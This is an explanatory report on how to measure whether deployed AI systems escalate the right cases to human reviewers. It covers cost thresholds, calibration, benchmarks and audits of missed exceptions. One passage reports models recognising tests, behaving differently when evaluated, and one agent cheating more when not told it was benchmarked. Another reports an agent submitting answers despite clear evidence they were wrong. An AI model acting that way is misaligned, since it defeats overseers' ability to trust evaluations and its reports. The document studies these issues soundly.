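# Measuring whether deployed AI systems know which cases to escalate to humans

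## What does it mean to know when to escalate?

Many organisations let software decide routine cases and have people handle the rest. A lender's system, for example, may approve most loan applications itself and pass some to an underwriter. An automated system escalates when it passes a case, or one decision within it, to a person. The technical literature usually calls this deferral. The arrangement works only if the system escalates the right cases, because each escalation takes someone's time and nobody reviews the cases that the system wrongly keeps.

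Suppose an online shop receives 1,000 refund requests in a week. An automated system reads each request and either settles it or puts it in a queue for a member of staff. Of these requests, 100 are exceptions, meaning cases that should go to a person, and the system escalates 150 requests in total. Each request then has one of four outcomes.

| | Exception | Not an exception | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
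| Escalated | 60 rightly escalated | 90 unnecessary escalations | 150 |
| Handled by the system alone | 40 missed exceptions | 810 rightly handled | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The table gives three measures. The escalation rate is the share of all cases that go to a person, here 150 of 1,000, or 15%. Escalation precision is the share of escalated cases that were exceptions, here 60 of 150, or 40%. Escalation recall is the share of all exceptions that the system escalated, here 60 of 100, or 60%. "The system knows when to escalate" is shorthand for saying that the cases it escalates are exceptions and that it misses few exceptions, and doesn't imply that the system is aware of anything.

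The escalation rate is the easiest of the three to obtain, since it needs only a count, but on its own it is a nearly worthless measure of quality. Escalating 150 requests at random would give the same 15% rate and catch only about 15 of the 100 exceptions. Customer-support teams often watch a related number, "deflection". *The Agent Escalation Policy* (tianpan.co, 2026), an engineer's blog post, criticizes that number for lumping together customers whose problem the bot solved and customers who gave up after a useless answer. Precision takes a little more work, because the staff who review the 150 cases have to record which ones needed them. Recall is the hardest to measure because it depends on the 40 missed exceptions, which are among the 850 requests that nobody reviewed.

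Overall accuracy does not solve the problem. The shop's system sorted 870 of 1,000 requests correctly, or 87%, but a system that never escalated anything would score 90%. *Customer support agent*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic for businesses that build on its Claude models, instead tells them to track correctly escalated conversations against those that should have been escalated but were not. It sets a target of at least 95% for this "escalation accuracy", which is the same measure as recall. The shop's system reaches only 60%. A recall target needs a second measure, though, because a system that escalates everything meets it perfectly.

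### Three definitions of an exception

The table is based on the assumption that someone has already decided which 100 requests are exceptions. Operators can decide this in at least three ways, which give different results.

An exception by error is a case that the system would get wrong. Identifying one requires a reference standard, meaning a judgement or later outcome that counts as the truth. An exception by comparison is a case that a person would handle better than the system, by more than the review costs. An exception by mandate is a case that a law or company policy reserves for a person, however confident the system is.

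One of the tickets that tianpan.co describes was an exception under only one of the three definitions. An AI support agent had gathered all the context and classified the customer's request correctly. It escalated only because policy required a person to approve the refund, and the person closed the ticket in thirty seconds. The case was an exception by mandate, so the system was right to escalate it. It was not an exception by error, because the system had it right, or by comparison, because the reviewer added nothing.

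Error and comparison can also give different results. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a hypothetical model that detects melanoma but does badly on the non-pigmented kind, and a doctor who does even worse on that kind. A patient with non-pigmented melanoma is an exception by error but not by comparison, because sending the case to the doctor makes the expected result worse.

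Precision and recall depend on which cases count as exceptions, even when the system stays the same. Suppose that 30 of the shop's 90 unnecessary escalations were large refunds that policy reserves for staff, and that the system escalated every large refund. If exceptions are defined by error alone, precision is 40%. If mandated cases also count, precision rises to 60% (90 of 150) and recall rises from 60% to 69%. Enterpret's *The 6 Reasons Your AI Support Agent Escalates to Humans in 2026* advises teams to count policy escalations separately from failures. This is useful because an operator can check mandated cases against a list, and a missed one is plainly a software fault. Missed exceptions of the other two kinds have to be judged and estimated, and a high score on the mandated cases can hide a poor score on these.

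### What triggers an escalation

The simplest trigger is a fixed rule, such as escalating every refund above $500 or every message that mentions a lawyer. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build an AI Support Agent*, a programming tutorial, puts its rules into one short function that records a named reason for each escalation, such as a poor match between the question and the help documents. Fifteen tests cover every branch of the function. Anyone can read it to learn which conditions send a case to a person, but fixed rules catch only the cases their writer foresaw.

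A second kind of trigger escalates any case whose confidence score falls below a threshold. For a yes-or-no decision, the system can use two cut-offs on one scale, answering no below the lower one, answering yes above the upper one and escalating anything in between. *Chinese Decision* (Yan and Guo, 2026) describes a family of language models that answer multiple-choice questions without generating text, by reading off the probability of each option's letter. The software also returns a "sharpness" figure between zero and one, which is easy to mistake for the probability that the answer is right. On a two-way decision with a top probability of 80%, sharpness is 0.6. An operator who applied a 75% threshold to sharpness instead of the top probability would escalate many cases by accident.

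Neither trigger depends on who receives the case. Madras and colleagues proposed learning to defer, which takes that person into account during training. Their method trains a model together with a switch that either lets the model predict or passes the case on, and it minimises the errors of the whole pipeline, including the person's. Earlier work had applied a constant penalty to every case passed on, which they showed is equivalent to assuming that the reviewer's expected loss is the same on every case. For problems with many possible answers, Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave a training objective whose optimum matches the ideal rule of deferring when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right on a given case. The expert's strengths can also change what the model should learn. In one of their constructed examples,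 the data fall into two groups, and the expert is perfect on the larger. A simple classifier fitted to all the data separates neither group well, but one fitted only to the smaller group, with the larger group going to the expert, does as well as any classifier could.

More training cannot always teach a system when to defer to a human. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, prove that the deferral rule must be fine-grained enough to pick out the cases where the human is the better predictor, and that this can be impossible when the human relies on information the system cannot observe. For example, a doctor may have treated one patient for years and never have met another whose record looks the same. A rule based only on the record has to treat the two patients alike, even though the doctor may be the better predictor only for the patient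 they know.

The fourth kind of trigger is a language model's own decision to stop and ask, which comes from the same process as its other actions and needs no separate score or rule. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes training Claude on ambiguous situations and reinforcing the choice to pause, while trying to avoid an agent that stops at every possible question. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on one of Anthropic's studies, says that the company's programming agent pauses to ask on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. Comparing these rates doesn't show whether the agent paused at the right moments. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, point out that each tool call or committed change by such an agent contains an implicit decision not to escalate. The agent therefore has a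 threshold for escalating even if nobody chose one, and this threshold varies widely between language models.

### The cost rule

Where should the threshold be? Let c_w be the cost of a wrong action, c_l the labour cost of a review, and p the probability that the system is right on the case at hand. In the model of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, a correct action costs nothing, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × c_w. Escalating costs c_l whatever the case turns out to be. Escalation is the cheaper choice when c_l is less than (1 − p) × c_w, which rearranges to:

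escalate when p < 1 − c_l/c_w

If a review costs the shop $5 and a wrong decision costs it $20, then c_w = 4c_l. The threshold depends only on the ratio of these two costs, so it is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. At p = 70%, letting the system act alone costs the shop $6 on average, which is more than the review. At p = 80%, it costs $4, which is less.

C. K. Chow worked out this idea, known as the "reject option", for pattern recognition in 1957 and 1970, beginning with machines that read printed characters. As Mozannar and Sontag summarise this line of work, if rejecting a case carries a constant penalty c, the machine should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − c. This is the same rule when c = c_l/c_w.

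If a mistake on a large refund costs $500 and a review still costs $5, the threshold rises to 99%. A policy of sending every large refund to a person may therefore be a rough version of the cost rule. Even when applied perfectly, the rule produces unnecessary escalations and misses exceptions, because it relies on probabilities. With a 75% threshold, for example, a case at 74% goes to a person even though the system would get about three in four such cases right. If exceptions are defined as cases the system would get wrong, the precision of a perfectly applied rule can be anything from 25% upwards, so the shop's 40% is not evidence of a fault.

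So far the reviewer has been infallible. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju build this in by taking the person's own preference as the right answer. Now let the reviewer err with probability h, and let a reviewer's error cost as much as the system's. Escalating then costs c_l + h × c_w. Setting this against (1 − p) × c_w gives:

escalate when p < 1 − h − c_l/c_w

With h = 10%, the shop's threshold falls from 75% to 65%. Mozannar and Sontag allow for both terms used here, an expert's mistakes and a cost of consulting the expert, which can vary from case to case. Equivalently, the rule is to escalate when review would cut the chance of error, from 1 − p to h, by more than c_l/c_w, which is 25 percentage points for the shop. This puts the definition of an exception by comparison into probabilities. Each percentage point of reviewer error lowers the threshold by one point, so the right threshold depends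 on how often real reviewers err, which has to be measured.

Reviewers also make more mistakes on some kinds of cases than on others. Suppose the system has a 60% chance of being right on a request with a missing order number, and staff resolve such requests correctly 95% of the time. The threshold for these requests is 70%, so the system should escalate. On a blurred photograph of a damaged parcel, the system has a 50% chance of being right, but staff are right only 65% of the time, so the threshold is 40% and the system should decide alone. A single cut-off on the system's confidence cannot escalate the first case and keep the second, because the system is more confident in the first. This is the practical argument for learning to defer, at least where an operator has enough records of staff decisions to learn from.

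### Calibration and ranking

The cost rule compares a threshold with p, the true probability of being right, but a system supplies only an estimate of p. Calibration is the agreement between the two. A calibrated system is right on 80% of all cases where its stated confidence is 80%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant bias in the estimate shifts the effective threshold. If the estimate is ten points too high, a nominal 75% threshold works as a 65% threshold. The shop's system would then settle a request with a true p of 66% on its own, at an expected loss of $6.80, when a $5 review was available.

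A well-calibrated system can still be useless for escalation. If the shop's system is right on 90% of requests and reports 90% confidence on every one, it is perfectly calibrated. But a threshold at or below 90% escalates nothing and a higher one escalates everything, because the score doesn't show which requests are doubtful. Nalisnick and colleagues point out more generally that a system is calibrated relative to some grouping of the cases. If the only group is the whole queue, the system's average confidence only has to match its overall accuracy. The smaller the groups, the more the system has to distinguish hard cases from easy ones to be calibrated.

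For escalation to work, a system's scores must first rank its cases correctly, with lower scores for those it is more likely to get wrong. Imagine a second system whose scores all lie between 99.0% and 99.9%, with every error at the bottom of that range. Its calibration is terrible, but an operator with a few hundred checked cases could still find a cut-off that separates the errors from the rest. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) calls this ranking condition rank-calibration and proves that, when it holds, a stricter threshold never raises the error rate among the cases the system keeps.

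Improving a model's calibration usually doesn't change how it ranks cases by confidence. The standard methods stretch or squeeze the confidence scale but keep cases in the same order, so an operator who automates the most confident 80% of cases automates the same ones as before. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tested this with three neural networks of different sizes on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in a hundred categories. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant, improved calibration but left the ability to set errors aside largely unchanged, although it can reorder cases slightly when there are more than two possible answers. Averaging five independently trained networks improved that ability most, because averaging changes the order.

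Yan and Guo's three models, which are different sizes of one family, show the same split. Overall calibration error after temperature scaling rises with size, from 0.28% in the smallest to 0.98% in the largest, but the largest is still the best of the three for escalation by threshold. When each model keeps its most confident 80% of decisions, the largest is right on 94.7% of them and the smallest on 92.5%. The smallest model's overall figure also hides larger errors within the four subject areas, where its calibration error lay between 1.1% and 4.0%, because overconfidence on general questions offset underconfidence on medical and financial ones. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found a more extreme case in GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model. Its average estimate of its own accuracy, which they inferred from how often it escalated, was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%. But the estimate was 38 points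 too low on some loan decisions and 27 points too high on some judgements of toxic comments. With one threshold for both tasks, the model would escalate loan decisions it could handle and fail to escalate comments it could not.

Calibration matters when an operator takes the threshold straight from the cost formula. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes of case. Operators can instead set the threshold using their own checked cases, as Yan and Guo advise.

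### The curve of error against share automated

A risk–coverage curve shows how well a score ranks cases. It plots the error rate among the cases the system keeps against the share it keeps, as that share grows from the most confident cases down. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) credits El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) with making the analysis of this trade-off systematic. The system with 90% confidence in every case would have a flat line at 10% error.

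Yan and Guo report four points on the curve of their largest text-free decision model, for questions with a single correct answer. The table shows these points per 1,000 decisions, with exceptions counted by error. It also includes the shop's costs of $5 per review and $20 per mistake, assuming a perfect reviewer.

| Share automated | Error among automated | Missed exceptions | Precision | Recall | Total cost |
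|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14.0% | 140 | none escalated | 0% | $2,806 |
| 90% | 9.3% | 84 | 57% | 40% | $2,172 |
| 80% | 5.3% | 42 | 49% | 70% | $1,845 |
| 50% | 0.4% | 2 | 28% | 99% | $2,539 |

Moving from 90% to 80% automated adds 100 reviews, and about 41 of them catch an error, well above the one in four needed to cover their cost. The next 300 reviews catch about 40 errors, roughly one in seven or eight, so most of them are a waste of money. Total cost is therefore lowest near 80% automated. The calculation uses only the order of the cases and a set of known answers, so the result would be the same even if the model's confidence figures were badly calibrated.

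Rabanser and Papernot use as their benchmark an ideal system that makes the same mistakes as the real one but ranks them all below its correct decisions. If a model is wrong on 14% of decisions, this ranking would catch every error by escalating 14% of cases. The real model escalates half of all cases and still misses two errors per thousand decisions. Part of this gap can't be closed, because some cases would be uncertain on any evidence the system could have.

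Operators who cannot put a price on a mistake can choose a point on the curve by limiting either the error rate or the number of escalations. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) analyses the first approach, which automates as many cases as possible while keeping the error rate among them under a fixed limit. With a limit of 5%, the model in the table could automate a little under 80% of its decisions. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) covers the second approach, where the limit is set by the size of the review team, and traces it back to Chow in 1957 as well. If the team can take 100 cases per 1,000, the system keeps the other 900, and the curve gives an error rate of 9.3% at that point. The shop would pay $327 more per 1,000 decisions than if it automated 80% of them. That difference is a reason to hire more reviewers, and the escalation rate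 alone does not show it.

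## What do escalation benchmarks test, and what do they leave out?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with known answers. Because the answers identify every case that a system should escalate, testers can calculate its recall exactly. They can't do this for the shop's queue of refund requests, where nobody knows which 40 exceptions the system missed. How far a benchmark result carries over to a deployed system depends on where the answers came from and how closely the test cases resemble real ones.

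### Tests built on recorded decisions

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju took their answers from large records of people's decisions. They tested eight language models, two from each of four families, on four main kinds of case: whether a guest would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether crowd-workers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. As a side check, they also tested six models on moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, and these models escalated at least two thirds of the dilemmas.

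Each case took two turns. In the first, the model read the case and a sentence on how accurate a simple statistical rule had been for similar cases, for example that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. It then made a prediction. In the second turn, it saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. Because the researchers controlled the accuracy stated in the prompt, they could plot how often each model escalated at each level. They define a model's implicit threshold as the accuracy at which it escalates half the time.

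These thresholds ranged from 53% to over 100%, and model size did not predict them. GPT-5-mini had the lowest, while the smaller GPT-5-nano was at 91%. In the Qwen3.5 family, the smaller model had the lower threshold, 56% against 81%. Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B were above 100%, which means that by the fitted line they would escalate more than half of their predictions even if every one were certain to be right. None of these thresholds was wrong, because the basic prompt didn't say how to weigh errors against escalations. But an operator who replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini to get better answers would also get a system that decides far more doubtful cases without escalating them, even with the same prompt.

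The researchers then removed the sentence about accuracy from the prompt and worked out which stated accuracy would have produced the same escalation rate. By this measure, the models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini's overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled out in its average, but Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident on almost all types of case, by up to 41 percentage points. The method assumes that a model's unstated confidence affects escalation as much as a percentage in the prompt does. If the percentage has a stronger effect, some of the apparent overconfidence comes from the method.

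The researchers also tested whether better instructions can correct the models' threshold. They assumed that a wrong action is four times as bad as an escalation, which puts the right threshold at 75% under the cost rule. They then counted how often two of the models chose correctly between acting and escalating.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 62.0% | 64.7% |
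| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen3.5-9B unless it could also reason at length. Reasoning alone did not help it either, because although its predictions improved, it escalated less. GPT-5-mini improved with each change alone and improved most with both. The reasoning runs used only 50 cases per condition, compared with 250 for the others, so differences of a few points mean little.

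Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that took the accuracy from the prompt, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio and compared the result with the cost of escalating. The model then chose correctly almost every time, even on the film ratings, which the training had left out. Without the sentence about accuracy in the prompt, its score fell to about 84%, and to between 48% and 68% at the four-to-one cost ratio. It still did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. The model had learned to apply the cost rule but not to judge how likely it was to be right, which is harder. An operator would have to supply that number from checked cases.

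The study also counts a prediction of loan approval as correct if the lender approved the application, whether or not the borrower repaid. A model that reproduced a lender's bad habits would therefore look accurate and seem to have little reason to escalate. The hotel records are better because they show what the guest did. For loans, the study measures whether a model can predict when it will disagree with the lender, so an operator who cares about defaults needs different data.

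### Tests built on planted gaps

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI, uses artificial exceptions. The team took 150 programming tasks and 150 database queries that leading models could already solve. Annotators then removed information that each task needs, made it ambiguous or added something that contradicts it. For instance, one query asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The 300 tasks contain 1,131 such problems, or nearly four per task.

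Two checks make success depend on asking. The reference models had to solve no more than 5% of the attempts at a task when they had no way to ask, and at least one model had to solve close to 90% when every gap was filled in advance. Most gaps become apparent only after the agent has begun work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 63% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written request.

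The "human" in the test is another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, with a list of the gaps and their solutions. If the agent's question targets a gap on the list, the simulated human returns the missing information. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". Each question can fill at most one gap, so a typical task takes about four good questions to finish.

The main score, Ask-F1, combines the share of questions that were relevant (precision) with the share of gaps that the agent asked about (recall):

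Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This average stays low if either precision or recall is low, so an agent can't score well by flooding the human with questions. On a task with five gaps, an agent that asks 50 questions and fills four gaps has 80% recall but 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%.

But the formula also fixes how much a missed gap matters. When each relevant question fills a different gap, Ask-F1 counts one missed gap the same as one useless question. Suppose one agent asks 20 questions and fills all five gaps. Its precision is 25% and its recall is 100%, for a score of 40%. Another asks two questions, both relevant, and guesses the rest. Its precision is 100% and its recall is 40%, so it scores higher, at 57%, even though it will almost certainly fail the task, which requires all five answers. Equal weighting would be wrong for the shop, where a mistake costs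 four times as much as a review.

In spring 2026, four leading models given full information solved between 86% and 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts, and between 64% and 88% of the programming tasks. When they had to ask for what was missing, the best results were 38% on the database tasks and 12% on the programming tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex asked roughly one question per database task, too few to get the four missing pieces of information. Claude Opus 4.6 asked between four and five, but sometimes submitted an answer despite clear evidence that it was wrong. It did this in eight of the 20 database failures that the researchers classed as pursuing the wrong goal.

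The software around a model can matter as much as the model. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding tools, which come with their own instructions and ways to ask questions. Rewriting the instructions raised the share of tasks OpenAI's Codex solved from 7% to 53%, but Anthropic's Claude Code improved only from 3% to 15%. The version that helped Codex most said that it must ask questions and would fail the task if it didn't. That instruction suits a test where every task has several gaps, but it could produce many unnecessary questions in a queue where most requests are complete.

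### How far have scores risen?

By December 2026 the scores were much higher. On the live leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Muse Wonder 1.0 led with 79.67, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33 and Grok 4.7 with 76.00. The score column has no label, and the accompanying text describes two measures, Ask-F1 and the share of tasks solved within three attempts. The numbers fit the share of tasks solved, since 79.67% is 239 of 300 tasks and the printed margin of 4.17 points is the distance from that score to the upper end of its 95% Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions. Most other rows fit the full 300 tasks in the same way, though a few fit the 200 public tasks.

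The old and new figures are not directly comparable. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 24% in the text of the leaderboard page, which is older than the table, and 38.33% in the table. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from roughly 20% to 35.33%, but GPT-5.3-Codex stayed at about 4%. Scale Labs gives no reason, and the testing of some models may have changed, so it is safer to compare models within the table. There, the leader solves about twice as many tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the four models from spring, and the 41-point difference is far too large to be chance.

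Some newer versions scored lower than their predecessors. Claude Opus 4.8 is 6.3 points below Opus 4.7, and GPT 5.6 Sol is 7.3 points below GPT 5.5. Neither drop exceeds the margin of error on the difference, which is about 7.8 points for the Claude pair and 7.7 for the GPT pair if the runs are independent. This is a better check than the overlap between the error bars in each pair, because bars can overlap even when a difference is real. The 5.7-point gap between first and fourth place is also smaller than these margins, so the table does not establish which of the top four models is best.

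The share of solved tasks also doesn't measure how much the agent bothered people. An agent that asked 50 questions per task could still pass, and the current table has no column for precision. Allowing three attempts is also generous, because a deployed agent usually gets one. If all tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, an agent that solved 80% of tasks within three attempts would solve only about 42% on any one attempt.

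The cause of the improvement is less clear. Elfeki and colleagues had already shown that training can produce it. They rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model with 0.3 points for each question that hit a gap, deducted 0.1 for each useless question, and added a reward for the share of gaps found. The model improved on tasks it had not seen, and training on database queries also helped with programming. Developers may have used similar methods since, or newer models may detect more gaps without such training. Familiarity with the public tasks could also have contributed, and separate scores for the 100 private tasks would help show whether it did.

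### Giving credit for not answering

Other benchmarks test abstention, where a model declines to give a definite answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that were unanswerable, underspecified, outdated, subjective or based on false premises. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Training models to reason made them worse at it, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. A follow-up, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

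These findings describe models from mid-2025. The newer HiL-Bench scores show that current models are far better at asking for missing information, at least when the prompt offers them someone to ask, so the older result doesn't justify assuming that today's reasoning models can't do it. Abstaining is also a different ability from choosing which cases to escalate. If a customer forgot the order number, the system should ask the customer for it. If a question rests on a false premise, the system can often correct it, and if nobody knows the answer, passing the question to a colleague only wastes the colleague's time. A model could therefore improve its abstention score considerably without getting better at choosing cases for a reviewer.

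*Deference-Aware Evaluation for Human-in-the-Loop AI Systems*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes including deferral in ordinary accuracy measures. It counts an appropriate deferral as a correct answer and treats only confident wrong answers as true failures. The researchers applied this to six models that screened 2,729 studies for inclusion in systematic reviews. The model with the best ordinary recall was among the weakest on the new measure, because it included studies too readily, almost never deferred and made the most confident errors. This finding is useful because ordinary recall rewards a model for including everything.

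Whether a system can game the new measure by deferring everything depends on what makes a deferral appropriate. If every deferral counts, the shop's system gets credit for its 150 escalations and 810 correctly handled requests, or 96%, while a system that escalates all 1,000 gets 100%. If a deferral counts whenever the system states low confidence, a system can still score 100% by escalating everything and always reporting low confidence. If only deferred exceptions count, the system that escalates everything scores 10%. But this stricter version requires a definition of an exception that doesn't depend on the system's own confidence. It also amounts to overall accuracy, which at the shop favours a system that never escalates. No single number avoids the problem altogether, and a deferral score is hard to interpret unless the escalation rate and the number of unnecessary escalations are reported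 with it.

### What the tests leave out

Exceptions are much more common in these benchmarks than in most real queues. Every HiL-Bench task has gaps, so an agent that always asks for help is never wrong to ask, though it may ask the wrong questions. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju sampled their loan cases so that half were approvals and half were rejections. The share of exceptions strongly affects precision. If a system escalates 80% of exceptions and 10% of ordinary cases, its precision is 89% when half of the cases are exceptions, 47% when one in ten is, as in the shop's queue, and 7% when one in a hundred is. Recall would stay at 80% at all three rates, provided that real exceptions were as easy to spot as those in the test.

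Real cases may well be harder than those in HiL-Bench. Annotators can only plant gaps they think of, and the benchmark includes only gaps with a single, exact solution. This makes scoring reliable, but it excludes cases where two experienced staff members would disagree, which are often the ones an operator most wants a person to see. The benchmark also excludes tasks that no leading model can solve with full information, so it tests whether an agent notices missing information but gives little evidence on whether it notices that it is bad at a task. If an agent asks about a real ambiguity that the annotators overlooked, the simulated human calls the question irrelevant and the agent's precision falls.

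The simulated human is also unusually reliable. It answers immediately and its solutions are always correct, although it does reject some good questions. In validation, it recognised 91% of the questions that human annotators considered relevant. It also never tires, so the fiftieth question gets the same attention as the first. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) tries to relax this assumption by modelling a reviewer whose performance changes with workload, so that a late case may be better left to the machine, but its reviewers are still simulated. A system tuned to a reviewer that never tires could send a real team more cases than the team can examine properly.

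Errors in a benchmark also have no real consequences. A prompt may set the penalty for an error at four times the penalty for an escalation, but the error harms no one, and the ratio is known and constant. A real operator may learn how much harm a wrong refusal did only when the customer leaves, if at all.

The most recent concern is that models recognise when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. If an agent asks for help more readily when it suspects a test, its recall on the benchmark will be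 higher than in deployment.

Recognising a test doesn't always change an agent's behaviour, though, and when it does, the agent may do better or worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how OpenAI agents dealt with warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation shifted results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was right and in the other when it was wrong. HiL-Bench's instructions state that a knowledgeable person is available and that the agent should ask when it cannot find something. This comes close to naming what the test is about, so the scores may not carry over to a deployment with different instructions.

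The evidence is thinner for the newest models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that one line saying the environment was part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but hardly affected the previous version. The author calls this quick experiment very tentative. In its own audits, Anthropic scored awareness of a test as shaping a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, but *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how behaviour changed. None of these studies measured escalation. They give good reason to doubt that Fable 5.2's 77% on HiL-Bench would hold in ordinary use, but they don't show how much to adjust it.

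### Why use benchmarks at all?

Benchmarks still have two advantages over a live queue. If one case in a hundred is an exception, someone has to check about 10,000 live cases to find 100 exceptions, whereas HiL-Bench has 1,131 gaps in 300 tasks. Researchers can also run the same benchmark task with the information missing, with someone to ask, and with everything filled in, while a live task normally happens once, under one set of conditions. Elfeki and colleagues used this comparison to attribute most of the failures in spring to not asking rather than to a lack of programming skill.

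Benchmarks are also useful for rejecting a system before it does any harm. If an agent regularly guesses at information deliberately left out of test cases, even when its instructions invite it to ask, an operator has little reason to trust it with gaps that nobody has pointed out. A good score is weaker evidence than a bad one, because real exceptions may differ from those in the test. Operators can bring the test closer to real use by removing information from copies of their own past cases, mixing in complete cases in realistic proportions, and using the live system's instructions. Even then, the recall they measure covers only the exceptions they thought to include. To find others, they have to review cases the system has already handled without escalating.

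## How can missed exceptions be counted when nobody reviews them?

Staff see every unnecessary escalation, but they discover a missed exception only if something goes wrong later, for example when a customer complains or a borrower stops paying.

Suppose an operator can choose between two systems, A and B, for a queue of 10,000 cases a week, of which 500 are exceptions.

| | System A | System B |
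|---|---|---|
| Escalated cases | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Exceptions caught | 450 | 250 |
| Missed exceptions | 50 | 250 |
| Precision | 22.5% | 12.5% |
| Recall | 90% | 50% |
| Missed exceptions as a share of the 8,000 auto-handled cases | 0.6% | 3.1% |

The escalation rate is 20% for both systems, although B misses five times as many exceptions. Precision differs, but an operator who runs only B can't tell that 12.5% is a bad sign. Staff find 250 exceptions among the cases B escalates, and they would find the same 250 if the week had contained no other exceptions. They also review 1,750 unnecessary escalations, so they will probably ask for fewer. If the operator then lowers the threshold, B will miss even more exceptions.

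People also tend to overestimate how much they have found. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, recount a 1985 study in which lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident until they believed they had at least 75% of the relevant ones. They had found 20% on average, but 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, so the results looked good to anyone who read them.

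### Answers exist only for some cases

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar difficulty in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them, so the records contain no such outcome for detained defendants. A prediction program may do well on the released defendants and badly on the detained ones, who differ in ways the judge noticed, some of which may not be in the file. For cases like this, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a range of possible values instead of a single answer.

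The operator has a person's answer for the 2,000 escalated cases and none for the other 8,000. But the operator is usually better off than the court, because the 8,000 cases are still on file and someone can review them. Reviewing them doesn't help when the true answer depends on an event that the system prevented. Nobody can look up whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan, so lenders estimate how rejected applicants would have behaved, a method called "reject inference".

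Medical researchers call their version of the problem verification bias. Patients with an abnormal screening result usually get a biopsy, and most patients with a normal result don't. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in five. Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases of disease, a recall of 91% (doctors call this sensitivity).

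Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It scales the results from the patients who were checked up to their whole group. If 50 of the 75 patients checked after an abnormal scan had the disease, about 67 of all 100 patients with abnormal scans did. If five of the 40 checked after a normal scan had it, about 50 of all 400 with normal scans did. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cases, a recall of 57%.

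The correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy were no more likely to be ill than those who didn't. A doctor who orders biopsies for the patients with worrying symptoms breaks this assumption. An operator who checks only the auto-handled cases that looked odd breaks it too. The assumption holds if the operator picks the cases to check at random.

Counting missed exceptions requires checking some auto-handled cases. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that reviewing only the selected items, here the escalated cases, can never establish a useful limit on how many relevant items the selection missed. The remaining cases could all be fine or all be exceptions, and staff who see only the escalated ones could not tell the difference.

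### Random audits

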